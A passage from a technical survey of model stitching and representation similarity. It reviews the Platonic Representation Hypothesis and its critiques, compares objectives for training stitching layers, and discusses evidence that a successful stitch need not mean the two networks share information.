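The amount of training data mattered most at the middle layers, where performance dropped quickly as the sender's training set shrank. At the first few layers, all the senders did about equally well. Early layers also reached their final quality sooner during training. Bansal and colleagues inferred that some layers need far fewer examples than others, and tested this by training a network on 5,000 images, a tenth of the full training set. They then froze its first three and last three layers, about half the network, and trained the rest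 on all the images. The resulting network's accuracy was within 2 points of the original's. In an appendix, they describe the frozen part as five layers and give a gap of about 3 points.

So 5,000 images were nearly enough for the outer layers. The experiment is weaker evidence that the middle layers need the remaining images, because those layers could adapt to the frozen layers around them. Freezing the middle layers and retraining the outer ones would test that more directly.

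All these experiments used image classifiers, and Bansal and colleagues left language models to later work. Researchers have since found that the results of stitching much larger vision models depend heavily on how the stitching layer is trained. Critics have also questioned whether a low stitching penalty means that two networks share the same information.

### From image classifiers to all capable models

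Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, extended the Anna Karenina picture beyond image classifiers. They proposed that networks with different training data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and captions correspond to the shadows, and the world they depict corresponds to the real objects.

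Huh and colleagues mainly compared models by their nearest neighbours. For each item in a dataset, they found the ten items with the most similar activations in each of two models, then computed the share of neighbours that the two lists had in common and averaged it over all items. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks shared more neighbours with each other. They also compared language models with vision models, giving the language models captions from Wikipedia and the vision models the images. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models.

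Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations can solve many tasks than a few, larger models are more likely to find the best solution, and training favours simple solutions. But the highest agreement between language and vision models was only 0.16 out of 1, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. They leave open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or mostly disagreement.

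### Does the trend survive correction?

Larger models can look more alike just because they are larger. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes, width and depth. Width matters because if two layers of *d* neurons contain only independent noise, their linear CKA on *n* inputs is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). With the 1,024 image–caption pairs that Huh and colleagues used, this is about 0.5 for 1,024 neurons and 0.8 for 4,096. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, and deeper models offer more chances for a high score.

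Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling one model's inputs, so that images no longer correspond to their captions, and repeating the whole comparison hundreds of times. If τ is a score that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a perfect score stays at 1.

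They applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models and checked how strongly each measure correlated with the language models' ability. After correction, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to one another, but that little evidence shows the overall geometry converging. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since two models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours.

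*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* challenges the conclusion that only local structure converges. It points out that CKA compares numerical similarities while neighbour overlap compares only which items are related, so the two measures differ in more than scale. To compare relations across the whole dataset, the paper uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. After correction, the share of links that two models had in common also rose with the models' capacity, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968.

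That correlation is partly built in, because a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half the tree. The finding about distances is more convincing. The score fell sharply when it also required the two models to agree on the length of each shared link, and the trend with capacity weakened as this requirement became stricter. Exact distances therefore seem to converge much less than relations do, at both scales.

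### How fine is the agreement?

The neighbour results depend on how many items the search covers. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle. In a set of millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the original 1,024 queries and enlarged the set of possible neighbours to 15 million. Agreement between a vision model and a language model on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and on the single nearest from 0.058 to 0.001.

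Agreement stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood so that it always contained the nearest 1% of items. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%. They therefore argue that the "local" agreement that survived the correction by Gröger and colleagues was really agreement about broad categories. In newer language models, they found that agreement with vision models no longer rose with performance on reasoning and knowledge tests, although it still partly rose with performance on the older language benchmarks that Huh and colleagues had used.

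With detailed descriptions of ImageNet photographs, agreement between vision and language models levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Measured by ranking all pairs of images by similarity, it was then only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models.

This criticism applies mainly to comparisons between images and text. Two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, still shared 35–62% of their neighbours in the larger sets. The claim that Bansal and colleagues tested, that good image networks resemble one another, is therefore better supported than the claim that vision and language models are converging on one representation. Neither result shows what the models are representing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity between models does not by itself justify inferring a single underlying reality, and that some of the measured similarity may be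 spurious correlation.

### What the models might share

One explanation is that models encode the same attributes of objects as directions in activation space. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, write a model's activation for an object *X* as

$$f(X) = A\,\big(Z(X)\odot M(X)\big) + \eta(X).$$

*Z*(*X*) lists which attributes the object has, with a 1 for each that applies and a 0 for the rest. A zebra might have a 1 for "animal" and a 1 for "striped". This list is the same for every model. *M*(*X*) lists the weight the model gives each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. *A* contains the model's direction for each attribute, and η is noise.

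Under this account, a zebra and a horse share many attributes, so they are close together in any good model, but how close depends on the model's own weights, directions and noise. The account therefore predicts that models agree more about neighbours than about distances, as the corrected scores suggest.

Bangachev and colleagues tested it by extracting features with sparse autoencoders. The features often agreed better between vision and language models than the original activations did, which fits the earlier finding that superposition can hide shared features. They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than rare ones, as one would expect if scarce data cause the noise. But common words differ from rare ones in other ways too, so the correlation does not establish the cause.

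The choice of training examples may also matter. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, study networks trained to give similar activations to two views of the same thing. They prove that, under idealised conditions, an image network and a text network trained separately in this way learn the same representation up to a rotation. The main condition is that the two views in each pair are independent observations of one scene, such as two photographs or two people's captions. Two crops of one photograph don't meet this condition, because they share its lighting and viewpoint. A network trained on such crops may use some dimensions to represent these details, and no rotation can match those dimensions to anything in a caption.

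Balestriero and LeCun argue that ordinary language models have the same problem, because they learn to connect the beginning of a document with its continuation, and the same writer chose the words in both. In their experiments, a text network trained on pairs of independent captions needed 21.6 million samples to reach the same level of agreement with a vision model that a next-word predictor reached after 900 million. A version with 109 million parameters eventually scored 0.184, compared with 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion. So scale is not the only way to increase agreement, and probably not the most efficient one. But these scores come from the same 1,024 image–caption pairs, so they may also reflect agreement about broad categories.

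In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) looked for convergence in how activations affect a model's output. For each word or image class, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce it. They fitted a rotation between two models on some of these directions, then used it to map other directions from one model to the other. Between families of language models, the rotation preserved 92% of what the best linear map did.

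Directions also transferred partially between language models and 19 vision transformers trained only to sort ImageNet photographs into numbered classes, without seeing any text. A language model's direction, mapped by a rotation, raised the score of the right class by only 23% as much as the vision model's own direction. The best linear map reached 27%, so the restriction to rotations explains little of the shortfall. About two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes, which again suggests that vision and language models share mostly coarse structure.

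## Choosing how to train the stitching layer

Bansal and colleagues trained their stitching layers on the task, so their low penalties show only that some simple map lets the receiver classify well. One can instead train the layer to reproduce the receiver's own activations, either at the join or at later layers. The choice can greatly affect accuracy. Two large vision models joined at the same early layer reached 25% with one training method and 52% with another.

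### Four objectives

Let *r*(*x*) be the sender's activation for an input *x*, *s* the stitching layer, and *f*<sub>≤k</sub>(*x*) the receiver's own activation at layer *k*. Let *f*<sub>ℓ→k</sub> be the receiver's layers after the join at layer ℓ, through layer *k*, and let 𝔼 be the average over training inputs.

Task-loss matching minimises the loss of the stitched model's output against the correct answer *y*:

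$$\min_s\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_{>\ell}(s(r(x))),\ y\big)\Big].$$

A variant with "soft labels" replaces *y* with the receiver's own output, so the stitched model learns to imitate the receiver, including its mistakes. Csiszárik and colleagues tried both versions and found highly correlated results. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) treats the two as separate objectives because they sometimes behave differently.

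Direct matching uses neither the labels nor the receiver's later layers:

$$\min_s\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert s(r(x)) - f_{\le \ell}(x)\big\rVert^2.$$

For an affine stitching layer, this is ordinary linear regression. If *Y* is the matrix of the sender's activations with a column of ones added for the constant, and *X* is the matrix of the receiver's activations, the solution is *Y*⁺*X*, where *Y*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *Y*. This is the usual least-squares formula when the columns of *Y* are linearly independent. Otherwise, many matrices fit equally well, and the pseudoinverse gives the one with the smallest norm. Balogh and Jelasity computed it from only 100 images. Their small vision transformers split each image into 64 patches and add a classification token, so 100 images give 6,500 rows, enough to fit the 193 coefficients for each output coordinate.

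Final-feature matching, which Mai and colleagues propose, compares activations at the receiver's last layer before the classifier, layer *N*:

$$\min_s\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert f_{\ell\to N}(s(r(x))) - f_{\le N}(x)\big\rVert^2.$$

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, match the join and several later layers at once:

$$\min_s\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=\ell}^{N} c_k\,\frac{\lVert f_{\ell\to k}(s(r(x))) - f_{\le k}(x)\rVert}{\lVert f_{\le k}(x)\rVert}\right].$$

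The weights *c*ₖ add up to 1 and are equal by default. Dividing by the size of the receiver's activation keeps layers with large activations from dominating. The objective is essentially direct matching when all the weight is on the first term, and essentially final-feature matching when it is all on the last.

The receiver from the earlier two-neuron example, which computes 3 times its first activation minus 2 times its second, shows how the objectives can rank stitching layers differently. For some input, its own activation is (5, 1) and its output is 13. Suppose one stitching layer supplies (7, 4) and another supplies (5, 2). The first gives the same output, 13, but is 3.6 away from the receiver's activation. The second is only 1 away but gives an output of 11. The second layer therefore scores better under direct matching, while the first scores better under an objective that measures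 only the output.

### Direct matching against the task loss

Csiszárik and colleagues compared direct and task-loss matching on pairs of networks with the same architecture but different random seeds. The plain ten-layer convolutional networks and ResNet-20s classified CIFAR-10 images, while the Inception V1 networks predicted 40 yes-or-no attributes of celebrities' faces. The team scored each stitched model by relative accuracy, its accuracy divided by the receiver's.

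Task-loss matching gave close to full accuracy at most layers of ResNet-20, and its worst stitches in these experiments, after the first convolution, still reached 80%. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers, but its accuracy collapsed at several others. When a sender trained on ImageNet fed the face network, direct matching reached 93% to 98% and task-loss matching 97% to almost 100%, depending on the layer. Always guessing the more common answer for each attribute would score about 88%, so these figures are less impressive than they look.

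Direct matching also provides a useful starting point for training on the task loss. Csiszárik and colleagues trained 50 stitching layers on the task from random weights and 50 from the least-squares solution. Some of the randomly initialized layers got stuck at poor solutions, while those initialized with least squares did consistently well. Many later experiments, including those of Balogh and Jelasity, therefore begin task-loss training from the direct match.

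The gap between the two objectives widens when the stitching layer has less freedom. Csiszárik and colleagues limited it to rank 4, 8 or 16, so it could pass on only that many independent directions. Task-loss matching did better at every rank they show. The earlier direction *u*, which has little variance but a large effect on the output, helps explain why. Suppose the receiver's activations vary much more along another direction that its later layers ignore. A rank-1 stitching layer can supply only one of the two. Direct matching supplies the ignored direction, because that removes far more squared error, while task-loss matching supplies *u*.

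Sparse maps gave a similar result. Once 80% to 90% of the stitching matrix's entries were zero, accuracy under direct matching fell drastically, but task-loss matching still produced a usable map. Restricting the map to rotations reduced accuracy much less, and in the later layers the Procrustes map was as accurate as an unrestricted least-squares map.

Giving important activations more weight in the fit might improve direct matching. When Csiszárik and colleagues weighted larger activations more heavily, the ten-layer network's stitches improved considerably. Weighting each activation by its effect on the receiver's output brought no consistent gain, although it seems more principled.

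They tracked R² and CKA between the stitched activations and the receiver's own while training the stitching layer on the task. Both fell as performance improved. R² had to fall because training started from the map with the highest possible R², but CKA did not have to. They also stitched a network to itself, starting from a layer that changed nothing, and trained that layer to lower CKA while keeping the network's accuracy. CKA dropped below 0.7, compared with an average of 0.92 for stitches between separate ResNets, and accuracy stayed essentially the same. A receiver can evidently work well with activations whose geometry differs a good deal from its own.

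### Distant layers that stitch well

If activations don't have to resemble the receiver's own, a stitch might succeed between layers that have quite different functions. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that this happens routinely. They trained 16 small ResNets with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and used task-loss matching to join every block of each network to every block of every other. They had expected each layer to fit only its counterpart and perhaps a few neighbours.

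Accuracy was high whenever the sender's layer was at least as deep, relative to the length of its network, as the receiver's layer was in its own. A block near the end of one network could replace only the first block or two of another, and the rest of the receiver would then process an almost finished representation again. The pattern also appeared between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. Lenc and Vedaldi had seen a similar pattern within single networks when they fed later activations back into earlier layers.

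Stitches with untrained networks mostly scored low, so the stitching layers were not simply learning to classify. Hernandez and colleagues offer two other explanations. A late layer may keep everything the receiver needs, which for this task could be little more than the image's class. Alternatively, the stitching layer may be "hacking" the receiver by supplying unrealistic activations that happen to produce the right answer. Both can be true, because a late layer that has lost most of an image's detail can still supply an activation that leads to the right class, though not a realistic early one.

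They tested the hacking explanation by measuring how far the stitched activations were from the receiver's own. The distance was usually larger for task-trained layers than for directly matched ones, but the difference was too small and inconsistent to be conclusive. Directly matched layers did not reach high accuracy, even with 30 epochs of training instead of four. The one-sided pattern may also come partly from resizing. Late layers have smaller grids, so stitching from late to early enlarges the grid without losing information, while stitching from early to late shrinks it.

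### Is a layer most similar to itself?

Balogh and Jelasity used this observation to test the objectives. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers to classify CIFAR-10 images, varying only the random seed within each group. They stitched every layer of a network to every layer of the same network, because under any reasonable measure a layer should be most similar to itself. They also stitched between networks and checked whether each layer's best match was the layer in the same position, as Kornblith and colleagues had done for CKA.

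They scored task-loss matching by the stitched model's accuracy, and direct matching separately by the error of the fit and by the stitched model's accuracy. The table shows how often each measure picked the right layer. A random guess would be right 12.5% of the time for the ResNets, which have eight blocks, and 8.3% for the transformers, which have twelve.

| Measure | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, transformer | Different networks, ResNet-18 | Different networks, transformer |
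|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, by fit | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 100% | 100% | 19.17% | 18.33% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 100% | 100% | 12.50% | 8.33% |

Most of these measures could hardly fail the test within a single network, because there they compare a matrix with itself. Task-loss matching failed even though its training started from the direct match, which is the identity map when a layer is stitched to itself. After training, some other layer often gave higher accuracy. The test considers only which layer ranked first, so some of these failures may reflect differences of a fraction of a percentage point among layers that all stitched almost perfectly. Even then, the measure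 would have a serious fault, because it could not distinguish a layer from distant layers in the same network.

Direct matching's advantage between networks is mostly limited to the ResNets. On the transformers, direct matching was barely more accurate than guessing, and no measure did well, perhaps because corresponding blocks in separately trained transformers are not especially similar.

Balogh and Jelasity also ran Ding and colleagues' tests on image networks. They found rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 between the accuracy of directly matched stitches and differences in probe accuracy.

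### Activations the receiver never normally produces

Like Hernandez and colleagues, Balogh and Jelasity suspected the cause was that task-loss training leads to activations unlike any the receiver normally produces. They trained a detector for each layer to recognise such activations, rather than measuring distance.

Each detector is a complete classifier that takes one layer's activations as its input. They first trained it to name the class of an image from the receiver's normal activations. They then fine-tuned it on a mixture of those and the activations that unrelated images produce, so that the two groups would differ in a quantity known as energy:

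$$E = -\log \sum_{c} e^{z_c},$$

where *z*<sub>c</sub> is the detector's score for class *c*. If one score is 30 and the other nine are 0, the energy is about −30. If all ten scores are 0, it is about −2.3. The fine-tuning penalised normal activations with an energy above −25 and unrelated ones with an energy below −7.

They then gave the detectors the stitched activations for ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They report the probability that a stitched activation has a higher energy than a normal one, so 0.5 means the detector cannot separate them and 1 means it separates them completely. With task-loss matching, the detectors separated them completely or almost completely for most pairs of layers, even though the stitched models were usually very accurate. The exceptions were early layers joined to themselves or to their counterparts. With direct matching, only inaccurate stitches had abnormal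 activations.

Differences in grid size do not explain the result. It also held in the transformers, whose layers are all the same size, and in a ResNet built to keep its grid size constant. Transformers trained on ImageNet also stitched well between distant layers after only five epochs of task-loss training.

For distant layers, the abnormal activations may be a side effect, since no affine map could turn a late layer's activations into realistic early ones. The cases where a layer stitched to itself ended up with abnormal activations are the most telling, because the identity map was a perfect solution available from the start and training on the task moved away from it.

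According to Balogh and Jelasity, task-loss matching can still provide evidence that two representations are not functionally similar. It allows any activations that lead to the right answer, so if it finds no map that works, a stricter objective is unlikely to find one.

### Matching several later layers

Direct matching has the opposite weakness. It penalizes equally large errors equally, whether they lie in directions the receiver depends on or ignores. Functional Latent Alignment attempts a compromise by training the stitching layer so that the receiver's later layers respond as they normally would. It excludes the output from this comparison so that the stitching layer gets no direct information about the answer.

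Athanasiadis and colleagues first point out that Balogh and Jelasity had put direct matching at an unfair disadvantage by fitting it on only 100 images and not updating the averages that batch normalisation uses to rescale activations. They therefore trained it on the full training set, like the other objectives.

Their clearest experiment uses adversarial examples, images with tiny changes designed to make a classifier fail. They joined two ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers that both had 0% accuracy under such attacks, and trained the stitching layer on adversarial examples. With task-loss matching, the stitched model resisted some attacks, though it lost accuracy on normal images. Neither network had this resistance, so it must have come from training the stitching layer. With direct matching or Functional Latent Alignment, a stitched model resisted attacks only if at least one of the two networks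 already did.

Another experiment trained the stitching layers on images with small added marks that revealed the class, such as a square whose colour was different for each class. Neither network had previously been exposed to these marks. Task-trained stitching layers came to rely on them and did worse on clean images. Layers trained with the other two objectives mostly kept their accuracy on clean images, although they also relied on some marks when they connected deep layers of an ImageNet network to a CIFAR-10 network.

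The results for distant layers complicate Balogh and Jelasity's argument. Functional Latent Alignment uses no labels, yet it also gave high accuracy from late layers to early ones and not from early to late. This asymmetry grew as Athanasiadis and colleagues included more of the receiver's later layers in the objective. They conclude that stitching is inherently directional, and that averaging the two directions is enough to identify corresponding layers within a network. If they are right, the success of distant stitches shows what receivers can use, but it isn't evidence that the two layers do the same thing.

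### Large vision models

All these studies used small networks, mostly trained on the task they were tested on. Mai and colleagues stitched large pretrained models, and found problems with both basic objectives when the models were joined at an early layer. The results below are for DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, joined by the two-layer stitching network and tested on satellite images of 62 kinds of place.

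Direct matching left an error on the order of 0.001 at the join, but a much larger one at the receiver's final layer. After a cut at layer 2, any mismatch passes through 22 frozen layers, each of which can enlarge it. If each layer enlarged the error by 20%, the error would be about 55 times larger at the end. Final-feature matching made the final error much smaller and kept the error at the join about as low. Apparently, many maps had a small error at the join, but only some of them kept it small through the layers that followed.

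Task-loss matching failed for a different reason. Only the stitching layer was trained, and its only training signal was the classification loss, passed back through all the frozen layers after it. Mai and colleagues suggest that this signal is too weak to guide a layer that starts from random weights. They therefore train the stitching layer first by final-feature matching, which needs no labels, and then on the task. The table gives the accuracy after task-loss training from three starting points, with DINOv2 as the sender and SigLIP 2 as the receiver.

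| Cut after layer | Random start | Direct matching first | Final-feature matching first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.1% | 33.1% | 51.7% |
| 6 | 39.4% | 57.8% | 59.8% |
| 10 | 52.6% | 59.3% | 61.1% |
| 14 | 62.3% | 67.3% | 68.0% |
| 18 | 68.6% | 68.4% | 72.0% |
| 22 | 68.6% | 70.3% | 71.8% |

At layer 2, nearly all of the accuracy came from the first stage. Final-feature matching alone, with a linear classifier on top, reached 51.4% accuracy. Direct matching alone reached 49.4%, but training on the task afterwards lowered it to 33.1%.

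These numbers also limit the one use that Balogh and Jelasity left for task-loss matching, because a failed stitch is evidence of dissimilarity only if the training was good enough to find a working map. A stitching layer of the same form, trained differently, doubled the 25.1% figure, so that figure alone would have been poor evidence that SigLIP 2 cannot use DINOv2's early activations.

### Is the gain from the other model?

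With the cut after layer 22, the stitched model got 46 more of the 1,612 test images right than the self-stitched SigLIP 2 that Mai and colleagues used as a control, so only 2.9 points of accuracy could be due to DINOv2. The stitched model was right on 170 images that the control got wrong, and wrong on 124 that the control got right. This gain is modest, but there were similar gains on photographs of animal species and of aircraft, where at least one of the two stitched models beat both self-stitched models at each of the three cuts compared.

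The exception was CLIP as a sender. With the cut after layer 22, CLIP stitched into DINOv2 reached 64.0%, compared with 69.9% for DINOv2 stitched to itself. DINOv2 stitched into CLIP reached 71.9%, compared with 60.7% for CLIP stitched to itself. Mai and colleagues suggest that a weaker sender discards information that no receiver can recover, while even a weaker receiver can use a strong sender's output well. Lenc and Vedaldi found the same pattern with VGG16 and AlexNet.

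Mai and colleagues want a combined model that works well, rather than a measure of similarity. They note that if the stitching layer reproduced the receiver's activations perfectly, the stitched model would do no better than the receiver stitched to itself, so some mismatch may be useful. When measuring similarity, a perfect reproduction would be the best possible result. Their main application is a system that answers questions about images and normally runs two vision models side by side. Sharing the first 14 layers between the two kept 84% of the benefit of the second model and added 39% more computation, compared with 100% for running the second model in full.

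One of their experiments does bear on how similar the models are. They trained stitching layers by final-feature matching on 1.1 million general images instead of satellite images. With DINOv2 as the sender and a cut after layer 22, a linear classifier on the stitched model's features reached 53.8% on satellite images, compared with 54.7% when the stitching layer had trained on satellite images. The stitching layer trained on general images had no chance to adapt to the satellite task, so it must reflect a more general relation between the two models.

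### Which objective suits which question

Direct matching is the natural choice for testing whether one network contains what another represents at a particular layer. It takes little compute, has an exact solution for affine maps, and cannot give the stitched model abilities that neither network has. The results should include both the fit error and the stitched model's accuracy, because a small error at an early layer can still ruin the output. If the fit is good but the accuracy is poor, matching several later layers can show whether a better map exists.

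Task-loss matching is a looser test of whether any map in the chosen family lets the receiver do the task at all. For this test, the stitching layer should be initialized from a direct or final-feature match, and the result should be compared with those from a self-stitch and an untrained sender. If task-loss matching succeeds where direct matching fails, the receiver can use the sender's information, but perhaps only through activations it would never produce itself.

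When the goal is a working model, direct matching can quickly rule out bad joins. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) describes a model that ends in CLIP's later layers. It computed the direct-matching error for every possible join, then trained the whole stitched model. Joins with a large error scored below 5 on an image-retrieval test, compared with around 49 for good joins, and further training could not fix them. Among joins with a small error, the error was a poor predictor of which would score best. The join with the smallest error scored 48.3, and the best scored 49.7.

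Athanasiadis and colleagues (2026) compared training objectives across four architectures and found no clear winner. They say output-level matching may be too forgiving and direct matching may be too penalising. They also found that every objective they compared, including their own, can make two networks look similar even when they rely on different cues in the image.

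## Does a successful stitch mean shared information?

Researchers who stitch networks usually infer that if network A's activations work in network B, the two networks encode similar information. Hernandez and colleagues state this outright and hope such comparisons could support modest guarantees that a model is safe or fair. Bansal and colleagues make the same inference in reverse, writing that networks with very different internal representations "would fail to be stitching connected".

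Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built a series of counterexamples to the claim that a successful stitch means shared information. They define information as the patterns in the input that a network uses. A network that identifies birds by their shape therefore uses different information from one that identifies them by their plumage, even if both always give the same answer. The difference matters because of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that predicts the answer in its training data but not elsewhere. Two networks with the same test accuracy can then behave very differently on new data.

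### A colour network stitched into a digit network

The main experiment uses MNIST's handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In one version of the dataset, every digit has its own colour (each 0 is on red, each 1 on green), so either cue gives the right answer. Smith and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on altered versions in which only one cue was useful. They trained a digit network to classify the digit and a colour network to classify the colour, both on digits with randomly coloured backgrounds. They trained a third network on plain patches of colour with no digit.

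They then trained the stitching layer on images in which colour and digit matched. The digit network, which was the receiver, scores 97.8% on such images by itself. With a cut before the first residual block, activations from either the colour network or the patch network raised this to 99.9%. The stitched models also scored higher than the digit network alone at the four later cuts. Under the usual interpretation of stitching, these results would mean that a network that recognises colours and one that recognises shapes have equivalent representations.

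Smith and colleagues also measured the rank of the activations after the receiver's first layer, which is roughly the number of independent directions they occupy. At two of the cuts, the rank differed clearly between senders that stitched equally well, so the receiver was processing their activations differently.

This experiment doesn't prove that the stitched model relied on colour. The images still contained digits, and the colour network's activations may contain shape information that its own classifier doesn't use. This is especially likely at early cuts, since even random filters preserve much of an image.

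### Senders with no digits to pass on

To rule out this leak, Smith and colleagues removed the digits from the images used to train and test the stitching layer. They used only colour patches and gave each colour the label of one digit. They stitched the patch network into a receiver that had been trained on ordinary greyscale digits and was 99.0% accurate on them. The stitched model reached 100% accuracy at every cut.

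An untrained sender also reached 100% at every cut, because random filters leave ten plain colours easy to separate. This control would therefore have exposed the false success. On the images with matching colours and digits, untrained ResNet-18 senders also beat the digit network's own accuracy. But when the backgrounds were random and only shape was useful, accuracy with an untrained VGG19 sender fell with depth, as Bansal and colleagues had found for their networks. If an untrained sender does well at a late cut, the images probably contain a cue so simple that random filters preserve it.

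Smith and colleagues then removed the sender. For each of the ten classes, they chose one random vector and made 6,000 training examples by adding a little noise to it. They fed these examples to the stitching layer in place of a network's activations. The digit network classified new examples from the same clusters at least as accurately as it classified real images.

### Larger networks

Smith and colleagues repeated the experiments with ResNet-50s. The table gives the stitched models' accuracy in percent.

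| Sender and receiver | Cut before block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final layer | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters into ImageNet | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet into birdsong | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| ImageNet into Stylized-ImageNet | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized-ImageNet into ImageNet | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

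The random clusters are the most striking case. From block 3 onwards, the receiver classified the 1,000 clusters, one for each ImageNet class, far more accurately than it classifies real photographs.

The birdsong result is weaker evidence of shared information than it appears. The receiver identifies ten bird species from spectrograms, which are images of a sound's frequencies over time. The stitching layer was trained on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with each class relabelled as a bird species. The 88.4% accuracy comes from the cut before the final layer, where stitching amounts to a linear probe on the sender. It therefore measures only how well ImageNet features separate ten kinds of photograph. "Block 5" is probably the average pooling after the last residual block, so the same objection applies there. At block 4, the last cut that tests the receiver, accuracy was only 46.2%.

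Stylized-ImageNet is a version of ImageNet whose textures no longer indicate the class, so a network must rely on shape. Ordinary ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture, yet stitching their activations into the shape-based network succeeded from block 3 onwards. This may reflect shared information, since a network that prefers texture can still represent some shape. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that these larger networks have no clear ground truth, and they base their claims on the controlled experiments.

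In another experiment, they stitched a digit network to itself but shifted every label by one, so that the stitched model had to classify a 7 as an 8. The stitched model was about as accurate as the original network at later cuts, but less accurate at early ones. The sender and receiver contain the same information, but the receiver's later layers process each 7 as if it were an 8.

### Why separate clusters are enough

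A short derivation explains most of these results. Suppose the sender's activations form *k* tight clusters, one for each class, with centres *c*₁ to *c*ₖ. For each class, pick any activation *t*ᵢ that the receiver assigns to that class. The stitching layer needs a matrix *M* and a constant vector *b* that send every centre to its target. Let *C* be the matrix whose rows are the centres, each with a 1 added at the end, and let *T* be the matrix whose rows are the targets. The requirement is then

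$$C\begin{pmatrix} M \\ b \end{pmatrix} = T.$$

If the centres are affinely independent, the rows of *C* are linearly independent, and one solution is

$$\begin{pmatrix} M \\ b \end{pmatrix} = C^{\top}(CC^{\top})^{-1}\,T.$$

The solution exists for any targets, whatever the clusters represent. Regression has a similar problem when there are fewer inputs than dimensions, because R² is then 1 for any target. Here the number of classes matters instead of the number of inputs, so adding images doesn't help.

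For example, take three classes with centres at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The map

$$(x, y) \mapsto t_1 + x\,(t_2 - t_1) + y\,(t_3 - t_1)$$

sends them to *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃. An activation slightly off the second centre, at (1.1, −0.1), lands at *t*₂ + 0.1(*t*₂ − *t*₃). The receiver still classifies it correctly if it tolerates an error of a tenth of the distance between the two targets. Training on labels will tend to find such a map, because labels reward any activation that leads to the right answer.

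The argument fails when the clusters are too spread out, because the map carries the spread over to the receiver. Smith and colleagues tested this with random clusters and a receiver that was 98% accurate on real digits. The stitched model was 99.7% accurate when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate, and 96.0% accurate when it was 1.0. The drop is small because there are about 2,000 coordinates at this cut. With that many, two random centres are typically about 18 apart, while the noise along the line between them has a standard deviation of at most 1.

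The argument also fails when there are too many classes, since at most *p* + 1 points in *p* dimensions can be affinely independent. In the example, a fourth class centred at (1, 1) must map to *t*₂ + *t*₃ − *t*₁, whether or not the receiver assigns that point to the fourth class. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are well below the limit for the 2,048 dimensions before a ResNet-50's final layer. Smith and colleagues found that fewer clusters were easier to stitch, and two clusters reached 100% in the ImageNet network after one epoch.

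A stitching layer placed before the residual blocks has less freedom than the derivation assumes, because a 1×1 convolution applies the same map at every position. At one cut in the ResNet-18, each activation has 64 channels on a 7 × 7 grid. Ten cluster centres therefore contain 490 vectors, but an affine map can send at most 65 of them to arbitrary targets. The stitch can still succeed if the receiver happens to classify some of the reachable activations correctly. This limit may explain why the random clusters failed at the first two ImageNet cuts, though Smith and colleagues suspect that longer training might have worked.

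Any accurate classifier must have separated the classes by its last layers, because otherwise its final linear layer could not distinguish them. Stitching two accurate networks at a late layer is therefore almost guaranteed to succeed, and that success adds little to what their accuracy already shows.

### Information about the label

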